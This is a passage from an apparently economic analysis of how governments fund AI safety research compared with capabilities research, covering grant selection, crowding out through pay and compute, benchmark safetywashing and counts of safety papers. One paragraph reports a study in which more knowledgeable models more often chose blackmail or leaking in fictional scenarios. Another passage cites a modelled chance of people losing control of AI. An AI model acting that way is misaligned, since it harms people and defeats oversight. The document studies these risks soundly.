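In the first couple of years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals whose impact factor, roughly the average number of recent citations per article, was 18% lower than for comparable articles. They were no more likely to be top-cited within their own field, but their odds of being top-cited by other fields were 62% higher.

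A funder who judges an applicant's track record by recent papers, the journals they appeared in and their early citations is using the measures on which novel work looks worst. Someone who took a risk three years ago may have a weaker record today than a colleague who played safe, even if the risky work eventually matters more.

I wouldn't lean too heavily on the 40%, though.

High novelty raises the chance of a top-1% article from roughly 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100, so nearly all highly novel articles still fall outside the top 1%. Citations are only a rough guide to an article's value, and the data leave out proposals that never led to a publication.

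### When to back an uncertain project anyway

The funder in the model wants the highest expected quality, which makes sense if each improvement in quality is worth the same. That often isn't true of research, where a few projects may bring most of the benefit. In that case, uncertainty about a project's quality can make it more attractive to fund.

A capabilities proposal and a safety proposal might each have an expected quality of 1, but the funder knows much less about the safety proposal, so its true quality could be much higher or much lower. If an outstanding proposal is one with a quality above 2, which only the best 2.3% of all proposals reach, the safety proposal has a 12.4% chance of being outstanding and the capabilities proposal has a 2.3% chance. A funder who cares only about outstanding projects should therefore choose the safety proposal. It should do so even if the safety proposal's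 expected quality were 0.5, because the chance of it being outstanding would still be 4.2%.

This works only if the funder can spread its money across many projects. Suppose that a £1 million project has a 5% chance of producing £50 million of benefits and otherwise produces nothing. It is worth £2.5 million on average, but a funder who backs just one has a 95% chance of losing everything. A funder who backs 100 independent projects of this kind has only about a 4% chance of losing money overall. However, around 95 of them will fail, and the funder will have to explain those failures to the legislature, which may be why public funders find this strategy so uncomfortable.

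The US government has recently endorsed a similar approach. *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president from the director of the White House science office, argues that consensus review discourages transformative ideas and that agencies should build portfolios as a serious investor would.

The argument applies only partly to safety work. Venture investors can lose only what they put in, but a bad safety project can do more damage than the cost of its grant, for example if it produces a test that wrongly clears a dangerous model. Some safety work, such as routine monitoring, brings steady benefits with no prospect of a breakthrough, and funders should judge it on its expected value.

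### Do voters reward prevention?

Review panels don't set the budgets of AISI or CAISI. Politicians do, and they may have their own reasons to prefer visible results.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control, affected the president's party's vote in US counties. They covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and compared each county with itself over time, to avoid mistaking lasting differences between counties for effects of the spending.

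Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending brought the party no detectable gain, yet each dollar of it saved an estimated $15 in future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

The $15 is an average over past projects, so the next project might save less. But the gap is wide enough that the government was very probably underinvesting in preparedness.

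Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, won none, just like spending on prevention, although people could hardly have missed it. So the pattern may be partly due to voters liking direct payments, and not only to their ignoring disasters that don't happen.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters care about disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

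Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of such referendums on all topics. The sample is small, but it suggests that voters are not indifferent to preparedness.

The two studies may differ because of what voters knew about the spending. Survey respondents were told exactly what each governor had spent, and a referendum puts the spending on the ballot paper, but few voters in an ordinary election know what their government has done to prevent floods. Healy and Malhotra's finding that even large preparedness projects won no votes counts somewhat against this explanation, but they had no data on media coverage.

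If Gilens and colleagues are right, politicians could win support for AI safety spending by talking about it more. That is a more hopeful conclusion than that voters are incurably short-sighted. But support for flood walls may not carry over to AI evaluations, because the harm an evaluation prevents is harder to picture than a flood, which most people have seen on the news.

### When one of two tasks is easier to measure

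So far, the funder has been choosing between safety and capabilities projects. But the same researchers often do both, and a funder's rewards can change how they divide their time.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would then work harder on basic skills, but they might spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

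In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. If the employer can measure task A but not task B, it can pay a bonus only for A. Every hour on B then costs the worker an hour's bonus, so the worker shifts attention to A. When the employer needs both tasks done, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if A is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure B, the weaker the incentives for A should be.

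A university group might have a public grant to build a stronger model and to study its risks. If renewal depends mainly on the model's test scores, the group has a reason to put its best people on the model and leave the risk study until the final month. The safety share would not reflect this shift, because it counts spending and the government's accounts would show the same division of money as before.

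Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the job. The employer gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another, with weaker incentives. A separate safety institute is a version of this, and so is a fund like the Alignment Project that pays only for safety research. But splitting the job works only if the employer does not judge the second worker by the first worker's standards. A safety institute that has to produce a headline result every quarter to keep its budget again has an incentive to neglect work that is hard to measure.

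### Has safety work become visible?

By 2026, some safety researchers had work that demonstrated their capacity, although much of this argument assumes they have little to show. CAISI, for example, had published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. A funder can read these reports, see how quickly the teams worked and compare their findings with other people's.

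AI safety experts also see evaluation as a promising area for quick results. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical safety and security research by importance and tractability. An area counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Monitoring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, also ranked near the top. Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one area that was both important and tractable.

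The survey is small. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers took part, and some areas received just three or four ratings, mostly from people who work in those areas. It closed in March 2025, which is a long time ago in AI. But its results fit what AISI and CAISI have published since.

So some safety work does produce visible results. Evaluators in particular have a lot to show, partly because they measure what an AI system can do, as capabilities researchers do.

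Even evaluators can look less capable when they find nothing wrong. Suppose a strong testing team catches 90% of serious flaws, a weak team catches 30%, and neither raises false alarms. If half of all models have a serious flaw, the strong team will report one in 45% of the models it tests and the weak team in 15%. A funder who couldn't tell the teams apart beforehand should put the chance that a team is the strong one at 75% if it reports a flaw and 39% if it reports none.

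Evaluators therefore build their reputations by finding serious flaws. If developers get better at safety and only one model in ten has such a flaw, even the strong team will find one in just 9% of its evaluations, and its record will look weaker because the models have improved.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. They may persuade a government to spend more on safety, but they don't show that a particular applicant knows how to prevent incidents. There is also no obvious way to score an organisation for following NIST's incident-handling practices, because if it contains a problem early, outsiders may never hear about it.

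Interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, is a mixed case because researchers can publish a striking explanation of one behaviour in one model long before they can explain models in general. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated eight areas as very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some involved understanding models more deeply, including getting a model to reveal what it has learned. The rest involved security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting the supply chain for their hardware and software. Security is much like the accident example, because the best outcome is that nothing is stolen, and that is usually the outcome even without any security work.

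Funding by demonstrated capacity is most likely to do damage in these areas because they need larger sums for longer and will have less to show when the first grant runs out. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders will favour the most visible laboratories and approaches and may crowd out lesser-known but more useful work. They present this as a risk and haven't measured it.

If they are right, setting money aside for safety won't by itself prevent the problem, because evaluators and security engineers would still compete for the same fund. A government could double its safety budget and spend nearly all the increase on testing.

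## Whether money for capabilities research displaces safety research

Capabilities research can take money from safety research even if the two never compete before the same review panel. It can use up a shared budget or raise the price of the people and computing power that safety projects need. It can also help safety researchers by producing models, tools and training that they use.

### Shared budgets

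If a research council has a fixed budget of £100 million and a minister tells it to start a £20 million capabilities programme, it has to cut £20 million of other work, though not necessarily safety research.

Suppose the council would have spent £10 million on safety research. If it funds the new programme by dropping its lowest-ranked projects, and those include £8 million of safety projects, safety research loses £8 million. If the safety projects all rank near the top, it loses nothing. Cutting every project by 20% would take £2 million from safety research. A fixed budget therefore means that some research loses money, but which research loses depends on what the council would have funded last.

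The earlier model of noisy selection gives some reason to expect safety projects near the bottom of the list. In that model, a funder who discounts uncertain proposals places most of its successful safety projects only just above the funding threshold, so they would be among the first to lose funding. A separate safety fund like the Alignment Project is not on that list.

### Pay

A government can keep its safety budget constant and still get less safety research if a boom in capabilities research raises researchers' pay. Suppose it spends £100 million a year on safety researchers' pay, and the boom raises that pay by 20%. The same £100 million then buys 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the work it used to buy. Even if the government raises the budget by 10%, to £110 million, it still gets about 8% less work than before the boom.

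The rise in pay depends on how quickly new researchers appear. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, which is roughly the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If total spending on AI researchers' pay goes up by 30% and the elasticity is e, pay rises by a factor of 1.3^(1/(1+e)):

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Safety work that a fixed budget buys |
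|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new researchers) | 30% | 23% less |
| 0.5 | 19% | 16% less |
| 2 | 9% | 8% less |

The classic evidence for this kind of displacement comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Using a large American household survey, Goolsbee found that government research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of researchers responds little to higher wages, so much of any increase goes to people who would have been doing research anyway. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of government research spending may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research.

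This is close to the effect claimed for AI safety, since public money for one kind of research made another kind more expensive. But the research that became more expensive was at unsubsidised companies, and could have been on the same topics as the subsidised research.

*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999) reports that, in the study's data from 1968 to 1994, the higher wages went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not to mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. Many technical safety researchers know how to train and analyse large models, and capabilities teams hire for the same skills, so these researchers are probably like the electrical engineers. A lawyer who drafts audit rules is probably like the mining engineers. If so, higher pay would hurt safety research and evaluation more than oversight.

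The effect should also weaken with time. Higher pay attracts students, as Goolsbee accepts, and some of them will eventually work on safety.

### Getting researchers to change subject

Capabilities grants might also lead safety researchers to switch fields. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction, using NIH calls for proposals on narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children. Each call offered roughly $2–3 million in total. Myers compared the aims of each call with each scientist's earlier work, and looked at who applied. Scientists who applied to a distant call were accepting a bigger change for a chance at the money, so Myers could infer from their choices how much money it takes to get them to change subject.

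*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million in funding to change their research by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, scientists responded much more to funding calls close to their existing work.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

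If AI researchers are similar, a somewhat larger capabilities grant won't persuade many established safety researchers to leave. A government that has neglected safety would also struggle to attract researchers quickly with a new fund, and might lose them when the grants ended. Targeted funding may still be good value, since Myers found that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the extra cost.

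Switching topics could be much easier in AI than in medicine, however. A biologist who changes disease may need new animals, equipment and years of reading, while an AI researcher can sometimes study a different question about the same model. Students are the most likely to be drawn away, because they haven't yet specialized. If the available doctoral places are all in capabilities research, students who would have chosen safety may never enter the field, and a study of established scientists would not include them.

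### Computing power

Higher prices for computing power affect safety research in the same way as higher salaries. If other buyers push up the price of processor time by 20%, a safety group with a fixed budget can buy about 17% fewer hours.

But governments are small customers in the computing market. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. That is about $430 million a week. An extra $100 million of public money for capabilities research, spread over a year, would hardly affect the price of computing.

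This is a serious problem for the claim that public funding crowds out safety research, and it probably applies to pay as well. AI companies may well be making safety research more expensive, but if they are, safety groups would face nearly the same prices even if a government cancelled its capabilities grants. Public grants are a far smaller part of the market for AI researchers than the Cold War defence budget was of the market for aeronautical engineers.

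A government's decisions matter more when it owns the computers and allocates time on them. An hour given to a capabilities project is then unavailable to anyone else. As with any fixed budget, this displaces safety research only if a safety project would otherwise have received that hour.

### How capabilities research can help safety

Some safety work isn't possible until somebody has built the system it studies. For example, CAISI could not have tested GLM-5.2 before Z.ai trained it. Capabilities research also produces software and trained people that safety projects can use, and stronger models can do part of the safety researchers' work.

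If better tools make each safety researcher 50% more productive while pay rises by 20%, an unchanged budget buys 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 times as much work. If productivity rises by only 10%, the budget buys 8% less. In either case, the amount of work needed may also have grown. If new models need twice as much testing, a 25% increase in testing covers a smaller share of what is needed than before.

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe similar benefits when public money helps companies' research. A company's staff can learn about the latest science by working on a public contract. The contract can also pay for a test facility or a specialist team, which makes the company's next project cheaper. Capabilities funding could help safety research in the same way if a public grant buys a computing cluster that a safety group can use afterwards.

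These benefits can take years to appear. In their review, a study by Toole of American drug companies found that when the stock of publicly funded basic research grew by 10%, the companies' own research spending grew by about 5%, but only after six to eight years. With a similar delay, today's capabilities grants would benefit safety researchers several generations of AI models too late.

### Public money and company money

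Most of the literature on crowding out is about whether public research money displaces private research money. Little of it is about whether money for one topic displaces money for another, so it is only indirectly relevant to AI safety.

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results and found that 11 reported substitution, meaning that public money replaced private money on balance. The answer depended heavily on the level at which researchers looked:

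| Level of the data | Results | Reporting substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and smaller units | 19 | 9 |
| Industries and whole economies | 14 | 2 |

Individual results varied a lot. Wallsten found that US grants to small businesses displaced the companies' own spending almost dollar for dollar, although the estimate is based on only 81 publicly traded firms. Levy and Terleckyj, using national data from 1949 to 1981, found that an extra dollar of government contract research brought in 27 cents of private money.

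The low number of substitution results for industries and whole economies is limited evidence against crowding out. Governments and companies both spend more on research when a field looks promising, so public and private spending can rise together without either causing the other. Higher pay can also make crowding out look like crowding in. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers on £100,000 each, 9,000 in companies and 1,000 on public grants. The government then hires 500 of the company researchers, and everyone's pay rises to £120,000. Companies now employ 8,500 researchers, but their wage bill has gone up from £900 million to £1,020 million. An extra £80 million of public money appears to have brought in £120 million of private money, even though companies are doing less research.

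Anyone who compares only the budgets for safety and capabilities research could miss displacement, because both budgets could rise every year while the number of people working on safety falls.

Studies since 2000 have more often found that subsidies stimulate companies' own research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) also found this crowding in, using data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. To address the problem of promising fields, it looked at changes in government research money that could be predicted from defence spending. Defence budgets often change for military and political reasons, not because an industry's research has become more attractive, so any response by companies is more likely to be a result of the public money.

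Supporters of public research usually welcome grants that draw in private spending, but this effect is not obviously good for AI safety. If a $100 million capabilities grant only replaces money that a company would have spent, total spending on capabilities research stays the same and doesn't push up researchers' pay. If the grant draws in another $27 million, as in Levy and Terleckyj's estimate, spending grows by $127 million, and demand for researchers grows with it. So the more private capabilities research public money stimulates, the more it could raise the costs of safety research.

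David and colleagues also warn that agencies under pressure to show high success rates may choose projects with high private returns, which companies would have paid for anyway. Funders who insist on demonstrated capacity might easily do this. If they did, they would waste public money on capabilities research but do little harm to safety research through the labour market, because the capabilities research would have happened without them.

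### A model of computing inside one company

Within a single AI company, the supply of computing power is much closer to fixed, at least for a few months, because companies order most of it well in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, models a company that divides its computing among capabilities research, safety research and customers. It examines where extra computing for safety should come from if a regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible for a given loss of service to customers. It doesn't test whether capabilities research has displaced safety research.

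In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways of pacing AI development, a company starts with 50% of its computing going to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The total doubles every six months, so safety's computing doubles too, even if its share stays at 5%. Over 18 months, the company's AI goes from being able to automate coding to outperforming top human experts. If the company goes at full speed, there is a 75% chance in the example that people permanently lose control of AI along the way, though this figure is not an estimate from data.

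The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing that goes to capabilities research. If the company halves that share, progress slows by 29% at any given level of AI and total computing. The company finishes only 4.1 months late because its computing keeps growing in the meantime.

If safety's share of computing is s, safety researchers learn at

½ + ½√(s / 5%)

times their original rate. The first half is learning that needs no dedicated computing, for instance from studying models already in use. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

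The risk at any moment is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The h part builds up with every month that a dangerous system exists, and the k part with every step forward. Both h and k can grow as the AI gets stronger, but more safety knowledge shrinks the whole risk from then on.

Moving computing from capabilities research to safety research delays each new level of AI, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before it arrives but also means people live with each level for longer. Moving computing from customers instead doesn't change when new levels arrive. With the model's main numbers, the extra learning time matters more than the longer exposure, so a unit of computing taken from capabilities research reduces total risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. The advantage reverses if safety research is less than about a sixth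 as productive as the model assumes.

Slowing capabilities research also makes customers wait longer for better AI and for the computing that the company can release once that research is finished. The answer depends on how much of that computing customers could use. If they could use 95% of the company's total straight away, the delay would hurt them so much that they should give up the computing for safety research themselves. If they could use no more than their original 45%, capabilities research should give up some as well. The break-even point is 63.5%.

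These results assume that the regulator will accept the loss of 11.5% of the services customers would have had over the 18 months. If the regulator accepts a larger loss, customers have less computing left, so each further unit taken from them hurts them more. Above about 30%, taking computing from capabilities research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed computing.

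The last main result is that safety research should get most of its extra computing early, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk and customers lose less while the models are still weak. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. If the company instead spends heavily on safety at the start and less later, with the same total loss to customers, the risk falls to 51%. Allowing the regulator to cut capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point.

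Even when total funding is fixed, safety research's share can nearly triple without any cut to capabilities research. Extra money for either can come from a third use, if there is one to cut.

That conclusion depends on how the company divides its computing. If capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the total, it becomes the cheaper source of extra computing for safety, regardless of how much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those accounts that extra safety computing should come from slowing capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

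Where the cut should fall also depends on how quickly customers' benefits level off as they get more computing. The model assumes that benefits grow with the square root of computing. With a fourth root, the cut should always fall on capabilities research, while with a power of three quarters, it should fall on customers in both of the cases above. No measurement settles which curve is right, but short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest that benefits level off quickly.

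The model has other limits. It covers one company and represents rivals only through a rule that no milestone may slip by more than 12 months. Total computing power grows on a fixed schedule, although a company that serves fewer customers would presumably have less money to buy more. The plans with varying shares are the best that a computer search found, and better ones may exist.

It is not always possible to distinguish computing used for safety from computing used for capabilities. When safety work does not also advance capabilities, a regulator who fixes each one's share of computing before knowing how productive safety research will be raises risk by at most 0.15 percentage points. When it does, the increase can reach nearly six points if customers can use all the freed computing, because the regulator could have required more safety work than it did.

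### Do companies fill the gap?

AI companies pay for safety research themselves, so they might fund what governments don't. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026. Both figures appear in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The first was a promise and the second relied on rough labels, so neither is a good guide to what companies spend on safety in a typical year.

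Even a company that takes safety seriously will probably leave some worthwhile research undone. Consider two projects that each cost £10 million, with these benefits:

| Project | To the company that pays | To other AI companies | To the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6 million | £9 million | £15 million | £30 million |
| B | £3 million | £5 million | £22 million | £30 million |

Neither project is worth its £10 million cost to the company that would pay for it. Project A is worth £15 million to the companies as a group, so they could fund it together if they agreed on how to split the bill. They would not fund project B even then, because the group would get back only £8 million, so only a government or a charity has a reason to pay for it.

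Spillovers are only one reason for the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets. If an accident would cost £500 billion and the company is worth £50 billion, its owners have little financial reason to worry about the other £450 billion. Competition for market share also encourages companies to spend on their products. Finally, a serious accident at one company could ruin the reputation of all of them, and each has too little reason to prevent it because the others would bear part of the loss.

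The article proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, preferably from a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. Some insurers already pay for safety research in other industries. A mutual would gain from fewer accidents at every member company, so it could have a reason to fund work that no single member would. It would still have little reason to care about damage above its policy limits.

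Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about how federal funding affected company spending on energy technology, in a study that David and colleagues reviewed. For each extra federal dollar, companies spent six cents more of their own money over two years. When the government cut a dollar, they spent 25 cents less over the first two years and another 19 cents less in the third. Energy research in the early 1980s differs greatly from AI safety research, but the result is a reason not to assume that companies would replace lost public funding.

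Public money for safety research can also displace private money for it. If a government pays for tests that a company would have run anyway to protect its product, the money adds little. David and colleagues say that governments should in principle choose projects that companies are unlikely to take on or do enough of. In the example, that means choosing project B, even if the team proposing A has a much better record.

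### What a causal test would need

Testing whether public money for capabilities research displaces safety research requires a change in capabilities spending made for reasons unrelated to safety. An increase from a general budget deal would be better than one that legislators passed because a new model had alarmed them, since the same alarm could also raise safety spending.

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) used the historical record to classify significant changes in research appropriations at five large US agencies since the Second World War. They found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity. A researcher could classify changes in AI budgets in the same way, then track what happened to safety work instead of productivity.

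The test would also need to compare similar agencies. For example, two agencies might each support 20 safety researchers, but only one gets a large increase for capabilities research. If that agency supports 24 safety researchers five years later and the other supports 30, the increase crowded out six, provided nothing else had changed differently between them. Measuring spending instead of counting researchers could hide this loss if pay had risen. Someone would also have to check whether the six found jobs at companies or charities, because then safety research as a whole might have lost nothing.

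None of the studies above runs this test for AI safety. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured innovation and productivity, and Goolsbee, Myers, and Moretti and colleagues did not compare safety with capabilities research. The studies make it plausible that money for capabilities research displaces safety research through shared budgets and pay, but they can't show how large this effect is or whether the benefits of capabilities research for safety outweigh it.

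Poor records would make the test hard to run today. Anthropic's 6% came from labels for a single week. The test would need consistent labels from companies, universities and public institutes for several years before and after a change in funding. Somebody would also have to decide how to label projects like Silverstein and Ganguli's work on optimisers, which could serve both capabilities and safety.

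## How large the safety share is and how large it should be

Governments do not usually report safety work as a separate line in their AI budgets, so anyone who wants to know the safety share has to work it out from grant announcements and agency accounts.

In the United States, even total federal spending on AI research is hard to determine. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a policy organisation, tried to track five years of it. It found that agencies do not report this spending in a standard, timely or accurate way, and that late budgets make single programmes especially hard to follow. It put the total at roughly $3 billion a year, based largely on agencies' budget requests, which do not always match what the agencies received. Any safety work is somewhere among more than 200 AI research programmes.

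Announcements also mix sums that cover different periods and buy different things. Suppose a government promises £100 million over four years for a safety institute. It also pays £500 million this year for a supercomputer that should last five years. The safety share then depends on the accounting:

| Method | Safety (£ million) | Other AI (£ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the announced totals | 100 | 500 | 17% |
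| Count this year's payments | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| Spread the computer's cost over five years | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Do the same, with safety projects using a tenth of the computer | 35 | 90 | 28% |

Someone arguing that the government neglects safety can cite a safety share of 5%, while a minister can cite 28%. A fair comparison between countries has to use yearly sums and count equipment separately from salaries.

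### Safety scores that track general ability

A project's label doesn't settle what the money buys either. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to track progress, measure anything beyond a model's general ability.

The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score based on its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

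| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
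| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

A team could therefore get a higher ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. The bigger model might still be safer in some ways, since more capable models make fewer mistakes. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, so a government that pays for this out of its safety budget probably adds little.

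Later studies have found a weaker link, or none. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models make dangerous choices, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models and found that the strength of the link can depend on how a single test is scored. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The usual R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

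The usual R-Judge score has a worse problem, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang, Han and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Both studies cover few models, but they are good evidence against treating safety as a by-product of ability.

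The same test can count as a measure of safety in one study and of ability in another. Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, as a test of alignment, while *PropensityBench* used it to measure general ability. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, has also been classified both ways.

Funding that rewards demonstrated capacity could make the confusion worse. A safety team that needs a measurable result before its grant runs out has a reason to pick a test where scores rise with every new model anyway.

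### Three definitions of safety spending

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, from a research group at Georgetown University, notes that the field has no accepted standard for what belongs in it. It is therefore best to count every budget in three ways, each of which includes everything in the row above it:

| Definition | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment research and testing of advanced models | The Alignment Project's grants, CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 |
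| Middle | Standards, robustness and oversight bodies | NIST's practices for handling incidents |
| Broad | Cyber and biological defence against misuse of AI | Securing hospital software against hackers who use AI |

Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Testing whether a model can hack a hospital counts as safety research under the narrow definition, while repairing the hospital's software counts only under the broad one. Research on bias counts mainly under the middle definition, when it helps people write standards or audit systems.

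If a project has two purposes, as Silverstein and Ganguli's work on optimisers does, the safety share should be given as a range, from the share with none of the grant counted as safety to the share with all of it counted. The total also has to change with the definition of safety. If a government spends 5 on safety research, 95 on other AI research and 20 on an oversight body, its middle share, which includes the oversight body, is 25/120, or 21%, rather than 25/100, because the 20 has to be added to the total as well.

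### What counts of papers show

Without usable budget data, people often cite counts of research papers. The best known come from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which trained a machine-learning model to identify safety papers in a very large collection of scholarly articles. ETO's definition of safety is broad in a different way from the one above, since it includes algorithmic fairness and explainable AI.

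ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), the share from 2017 to 2021 was 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, still about 2%.

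These figures are now out of date. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 American safety articles and 6,772 Chinese ones. Dividing by ETO's totals for all AI articles gives a safety share of 4.5% for the United States and 1.5% for China. ETO's figures for each country's share of world output imply a worldwide safety share of about 3%.

Safety research also grew faster than AI research as a whole in both countries. Chinese safety articles rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024 while all Chinese AI articles rose by 119%, so the safety share roughly doubled. The American share rose by about a quarter. The Chinese numbers are less reliable because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract.

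Two newer counts use a definition closer to the narrow one and cover only leading conferences. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. A forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, did much the same for three large machine-learning conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead counted "safety and reliability" papers among publications on generative AI.

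| Count | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI articles in English, 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 (part of the year) |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 14% of academic papers, 20% of corporate ones |

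Estimates of the safety share differ partly because they use different totals. About a tenth of the articles in ETO's total are about medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and many of those would never appear at a machine-learning conference.

The rapid growth of safety research at conferences is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the compounding link. If safety researchers fell further behind in every round, their share of papers would hardly have risen more than tenfold in five years. But government funding may have contributed little to this growth. Companies and charities pay for much of the work, and according to the forum post, most of the growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders it tracked.

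The papers also cover some subjects far more than others. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers are about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 of the 2,182 papers (1.3%) are about dangerous-capability tests, deception, biological risk or keeping control of an untrustworthy model. The forum post's count for those four subjects was 101 papers, or about 4%. The post also covers 2019 and part of 2026, but its method was similar, so the size of the difference shows that counts for small subjects are rough.

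Silva set out to show what such a narrow definition leaves out. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and none names Black communities. Counting AI ethics as safety would have almost doubled the 2025 share, from 6.4% to 12.4%.

None of these counts measures spending. If five safety papers cost £50,000 each and 95 capabilities papers cost £500,000 each, safety has 5% of the papers but only about 0.5% of the spending. Counts can also understate safety's share, because a government institute may spend millions on testing models and publish reports that no conference count includes. ETO's *Documentation* warns that companies and armed forces leave much of their research unpublished, and that papers are only one indicator of activity in a field.

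### Jones's model of how much to spend

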